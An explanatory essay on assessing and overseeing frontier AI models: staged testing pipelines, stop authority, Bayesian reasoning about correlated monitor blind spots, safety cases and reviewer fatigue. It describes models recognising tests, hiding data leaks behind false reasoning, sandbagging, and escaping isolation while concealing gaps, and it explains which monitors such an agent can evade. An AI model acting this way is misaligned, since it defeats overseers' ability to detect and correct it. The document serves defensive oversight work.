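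Opponents can reply that a limit may do more harm than the behaviour it prevents. Another commenter argues that language models find and fix security flaws more easily than they build working attacks, so restricting them could hurt careful defenders most, but adds that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously trying to protect, which weakens the argument. O'Brien wants developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to invest in much stronger safeguards. He also wants these models to remain available, because outside safety researchers study them and use them as assistants. Limits that keep those researchers away from a model can prolong the lack of understanding that justified the limits.

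Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and withholding a model for a month costs $50 million. Withholding it is worthwhile if this prevents a disaster whose probability is above roughly 0.5%. Overseers who understand the model well might put the probability at 0.1% and release it. Overseers who can only say that it lies between 0.01% and 5% have a reason to wait if they expect to learn enough during the month to narrow the range. If they learn nothing, they will face the same choice a month later with $50 million less. Developers who restrict a model because they don't understand it should therefore state what evidence would lead them to lift the restriction and pay for the work to get that evidence.

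Developers have a stronger reason to restrict open-weight models before release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can release it and tighten the limits later, as OpenAI did with its security restrictions. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or add a safeguard to every copy, so mistakes in the original assessment are permanent.

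## Combining the five measures

Some measures spoil others if a developer uses them in the wrong order. A probe that has shaped training can no longer assess the finished model, and a published test item can't go into the next blind test. The developer therefore has to plan the assessment before training starts, including which tests and probes to keep from the people who train the model.

### From training to use

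| Step | Who does it | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep documents about current tests out of the training data | The developer's data team, using lists and marker strings from the test designers | The model completes a marker string or knows details of a current test |
| 2. Measure how well the model recognises tests | An evaluation team that takes no part in training | Recognition exceeds a limit set in advance |
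| 3. Run blind tests | The same team, with graders who don't know which model they are grading | Graders confirm more serious offences than the rule fixed beforehand allows |
| 4. Repeat the tests with changed activations | Interpretability staff | Misconduct rises more than it does with control directions |
| 5. Apply probes kept out of training | Interpretability staff who take no part in training | Follow-up confirms what a probe flagged |
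| 6. Check the developer's claims and repeat a random part of steps 2 to 5 | Outside auditors, who make the draw themselves | A repeated result differs by more than chance, or the developer withholds evidence that a claim needs |
| 7. Set limits on use | Senior reviewers with a veto, who don't answer for the release date | An important claim still lacks evidence |

A stop at step 1 or 2 means the tests are faulty. The evaluation team replaces the items the model knows or recognises, then measures again. A stop at any of steps 3 to 5 means the model may be unsafe. However, a rise in misconduct at step 4 can also come from damage to the model, so the team has to rule that out.

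If the developer responds with more training, the process starts again from step 2 with new items and a new probe. OpenAI may face this with its cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to build later models from the same base.

Random review of real episodes can't begin until someone uses the model. At step 7, the reviewers should therefore approve a small internal release first, have people read a random sample of its logs, and use the results to decide on wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar process with three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

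The limits at step 7 should follow from what the assessors couldn't establish. If no blind test lasted longer than an hour, the developer can end each session after an hour. If the auditors couldn't confirm that monitors catch sabotage in code, people can check the model's code before anyone runs it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards that apply a similar principle to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crossed a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well overseers can monitor the model. OpenAI proposes to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories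 and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Who can stop a run

Some problems need a response before the next review. In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for stopping work while a model is running. Classifiers read activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation it monitors.

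Once someone gives the order, OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project doesn't have to build its own off switch. The full sequence can still take an hour, so acts that nobody can undo need approval beforehand.

Pausing by default matters because the people in charge may have reasons to continue. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI told the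 Times that it takes security concerns seriously. Employees who raise such a warning need access to someone who has the authority to stop a run and isn't responsible for the schedule.

A pause can also halt the safety work needed to end it. When OpenAI moved paused work to more secure systems in August, it prioritized safety and alignment.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has passed a blind test, a random review and a probe. Before the assessment, the overseers put the chance of hidden misconduct at 10%. This figure and the error rates below are invented. Each rate applies to the assessment of a whole model, not to a single conversation.

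| Measure | Misses hidden misconduct | Flags a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test | 50% | 5% |
| Random review | 40% | 2% |
| Probe | 40% | 1% |

If the misses are independent, a model with hidden misconduct passes all three with probability

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08.

If the false alarms are also independent, a safe model passes all three with probability

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9217.

By Bayes' rule, the chance of hidden misconduct after three passes is

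(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.9217) = 0.0080 / 0.8375 = 1.0%.

Now suppose that 30% of models with hidden misconduct evade all three measures together, while each measure's overall miss rate stays the same. The blind test misses 50% in total, so it must miss another 20 percentage points among the remaining 70% of models, or 0.2/0.7 = 28.6% of them. By the same reasoning, the review and the probe each miss 0.1/0.7 = 14.3% of them. The chance that all three miss the misconduct becomes

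0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 × 0.143 × 0.143 = 0.304,

and the chance of hidden misconduct after three passes is

(0.1 × 0.304) / (0.1 × 0.304 + 0.9 × 0.9217) = 0.0304 / 0.8599 = 3.5%.

Overseers who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of almost four.

Adding measures with the same weakness barely helps. Suppose a fourth measure never flags a safe model and also misses 40% of models with hidden misconduct, including the same 30%. If a model passes it, the chance that it has hidden misconduct falls only from 3.54% to 3.50%. A less accurate measure that misses half of these models, but also catches half of those that evade the other three, would instead lower the chance to 1.8%, because it fails for different reasons.

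Overseers rarely know what share of models would evade everything. With these miss rates, the share can't exceed 40%, and at 40% the chance of hidden misconduct would be 4.6%. A pass from the probe alone would leave a 4.3% chance, so without evidence about how the misses overlap, the overseers can't claim that the other two measures have reduced the risk.

Overseers can check whether the three measures miss the same models by trying all three on 50 models that researchers have trained to misbehave. About four models should escape all three measures if the misses are independent, compared with about 15 if 30% of the models can evade everything. This test covers only the kinds of misconduct that researchers know how to create.

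### How measures come to share a blind spot

Sabotage that looks like an ordinary programming mistake could escape all three measures. The graders of a blind test and the people who review real episodes may both fail to recognise it. If the same people labelled the probe's training examples, the probe has learned only from cases they could recognise.

Using one language model for several jobs creates a similar risk. If that model grades the blind test, reads the logs and labels examples for the probe, a weakness in it affects all three results. A misaligned model can also pass on faults through the data it produces. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI proposed guidelines in September 2026 under which developers should be able to trace where they used a model that turns out to be misaligned, for example to generate data or grade answers.

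*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such blind spots. Any observer, whether a person, a language model or a probe, sorts situations into groups, and Mahran calls this sorting a partition. The observer can't tell apart the situations within a group, so it has to reach the same conclusion about all of them.

An observer can't discover its own blind spots by looking at situations one at a time. If it can't distinguish honest work from a hidden leak, its report will be the same for both, including any statement of confidence. It can learn about the blind spot only from another observer that can tell the two apart. Asking a monitoring model what it might miss can reveal failures it can already recognize, but not this kind of blind spot.

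Several observers together can distinguish any two situations that at least one of them can distinguish. Adding another observer helps only if it can distinguish two situations that none of the others can. Suppose an agent is allowed to download a software library but not to send data out, and its overseers can read its reasoning and a network log.

| What the agent does | Written reasoning | Basic log | Detailed log |
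|---|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Mentions no connection | No connection | No connection |
| Downloads a library | Mentions a download | Connection | Library's address |
| Leaks data and admits it | Mentions a leak | Connection | Unknown address |
| Leaks data and hides it | Mentions a download | Connection | Unknown address |

If the reasoning doesn't tell two of these cases apart, the basic log doesn't either. It would stop a leaking agent from claiming to have worked offline, but the agent can still write that it is downloading a library. The detailed log exposes this lie because the address is wrong.

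Mahran proves a general version of this result. An agent that controls one source of evidence can use it to hide only what all the other sources fail to distinguish. This holds only if overseers check the sources against one another and the agent doesn't disturb the other sources. Overseers therefore gain more from a log the agent can't alter than from a deeper analysis of reasoning it controls. A probe also helps, to the extent that the agent can't shape its own activations. In Mahran's account, running one judge several times adds no new distinctions, and using several judges that draw similar distinctions adds few.

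The theory comes from a preprint by a single author, who offers its predictions as tests for future experiments. It assumes an observer either can or can't make a distinction, without assigning probabilities. Real monitors also miss cases at random, and a second monitor of the same kind can catch some of those. The theory applies better to the models in the example that evade everything, but it can't show how common such models are.

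### When measures disagree

Overseers shouldn't settle a disagreement between measures by majority vote, because a pass shows only that a measure found nothing, while an alarm gives people something to investigate. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, the chance of hidden misconduct depends heavily on which measure raised the alarm.

| Result | If misses are independent | If 30% evade everything |
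|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Only the blind test flags the model | 15% | 2% |
| Only the random review flags it | 41% | 13% |
| Only the probe flags it | 59% | 23% |

An alarm from the probe is the most informative because the probe rarely flags a safe model. The chances after an alarm are lower in the right-hand column because the models that evade everything never trigger an alarm, and the other unsafe models seldom get past two measures. After an alarm from the blind test alone, the chance is even lower than after three passes. This isn't a reason to ignore the alarm, because overseers won't know whether the 30% figure is right.

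When one measure raises an alarm and the others don't, the evaluation team should try to find out why. The team can repeat the test with fresh items, and someone who doesn't know the first result can read the transcripts. If the misconduct is real, the team should also find out why the other measures missed it and put less trust in those measures' earlier passes. If the alarm was false, the team records it and updates the false positive rate. If nobody can explain the alarm by an agreed deadline, the restriction on the system stays in place.

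Real use can also reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, which the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It also gave users more control before it restored limited access.

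### Conflicts between the measures

Auditors want others to check their work, but publishing test items that are still in use would spoil them. They can give the items to a second auditor instead. Before the test, the first auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set. Once the items are retired and published, readers can confirm that nobody replaced the difficult ones. The public still has to wait for the details, so the second auditor should report immediately whether it got the same result.

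Secrecy rules can also prevent staff from talking to auditors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three employees OpenAI fired in October, argue that people who work closest to the risks need to collaborate openly with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's safety-cases programme. The three ask for clear procedures, which would protect both secrets and staff. Developers can write down in advance which subjects employees may discuss with auditors and which need approval.

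The most realistic tests would use systems that a model could damage, so developers can split testing into two stages. They can first give the model opportunities to cause harm in a sealed copy of the environment, then observe its routine behaviour during limited internal use, where it has real tools and people can stop it.

Developers also have to test the barriers that isolate their models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. This shows whether the barriers hold against the models' current abilities, but a misaligned model that found a gap would have a reason to keep it secret. Human specialists and models from other developers should therefore look for gaps as well.

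Limiting a model's knowledge makes it harder to measure what the model could do. Assessors can test its full ability by giving a copy of the model the missing papers and further training in a sealed environment.

Suppose the original solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises and the copy solves 55%, and the developer restricts any model that solves at least half. The developer could rely on the lower result only if users couldn't supply papers or train the model themselves. It should use the higher result to decide how closely to guard the weights and whether to publish them. After the test, the developer should delete the copy.

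Assessors can do the same with knowledge about tests. They describe a test's scorer to a copy of the model, then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. If the copy behaves much worse, the original's good result depended on not knowing about the scorer.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that links evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A test report can simply list results, but a safety case must also explain why they support the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

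A very short one for the worked example might read as follows:

- **Claim:** the chance that this model hides serious misconduct is below 2%.
- **Evidence:** the model passed a blind test, a random review and a probe.
- **Argument:** three passes lower the chance from 10% to 1.0%.
- **Assumptions:** the starting estimate and the error rates are right, and the measures miss misconduct independently.

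Writing the assumptions down lets a critic challenge them. For example, if 30% of such models evade everything, the chance is 3.5% and the claim fails, even with the same test results.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that propose requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

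The documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the developer contains the model and how monitors watch it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds some specific safeguards. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, and staff should store transcripts so nobody can alter them.

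*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the review process. A team member who didn't write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The developer also needs a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

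The dissent report is probably the most useful part, because it makes someone responsible for finding what the authors missed. But a colleague who works with the same data and tools may share their blind spots, and everyone with a veto works for the company. An outside auditor could write a second dissent report. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI says it reviews safety before deployment too. thezvi thinks full implementation would be a large improvement but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

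A safety case also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Mahran argues that no behavioural test can expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model, so anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model isn't hiding it. In safety-case sketches from 2024, Anthropic avoided this assumption by imagining developers who can't rule out that their model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Such a developer has to argue that its controls would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it, for example because the model can't reach an outside network.

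### The limits of human attention

Many of these steps end with a person reading something and deciding what to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that doing this work wears down people's ability to do it well. People who have to approve one action after another stop reading closely, a problem called approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own opinion.

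Over time, automation can make people less able to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the current situation when the system fails. Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older forms of automation and from users' own accounts, so it doesn't show how quickly professional overseers of AI lose their skills.

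In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that overseers need to know what a system can do, observe what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A pause button, for example, doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it. They also point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

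In the worked example, if tired reviewers miss 70% of models with hidden misconduct instead of 40%, and the misses remain independent, a model that passes all three checks has a 1.7% chance of hidden misconduct instead of 1.0%. If reviewers see the probe's result first and always agree with it, their review adds no information, and the chance is 2.3%. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before they see any automated result.

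Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when nearly every alarm is false. In an earlier example, a probe followed by a language model produced about 118 alarms for every real case. A reviewer who checked 40 alarms a day would see a real case about once every three days. Two planted offences a day would give the reviewer something to find. The developer can also compare how many planted offences reviewers catch early and late in a shift, and shorten shifts if they catch fewer late in the shift.

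Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to notice signs of fatigue, rotating them between tasks and adding steps that make them stop and think. A developer could, for example, require reviewers to write one sentence about what an action will change before they approve it. This would be tedious for routine file edits, so it should apply only to actions that are hard to reverse.

Reviewers also need enough time and authority to act on what they find. If a release plan allows one day for reading 3,000 transcripts, and each takes ten minutes, the developer needs more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. It can hire that many reviewers, have a machine read most of the transcripts, or delay the release. If it does none of these, the safety case should give the number of transcripts that people read.
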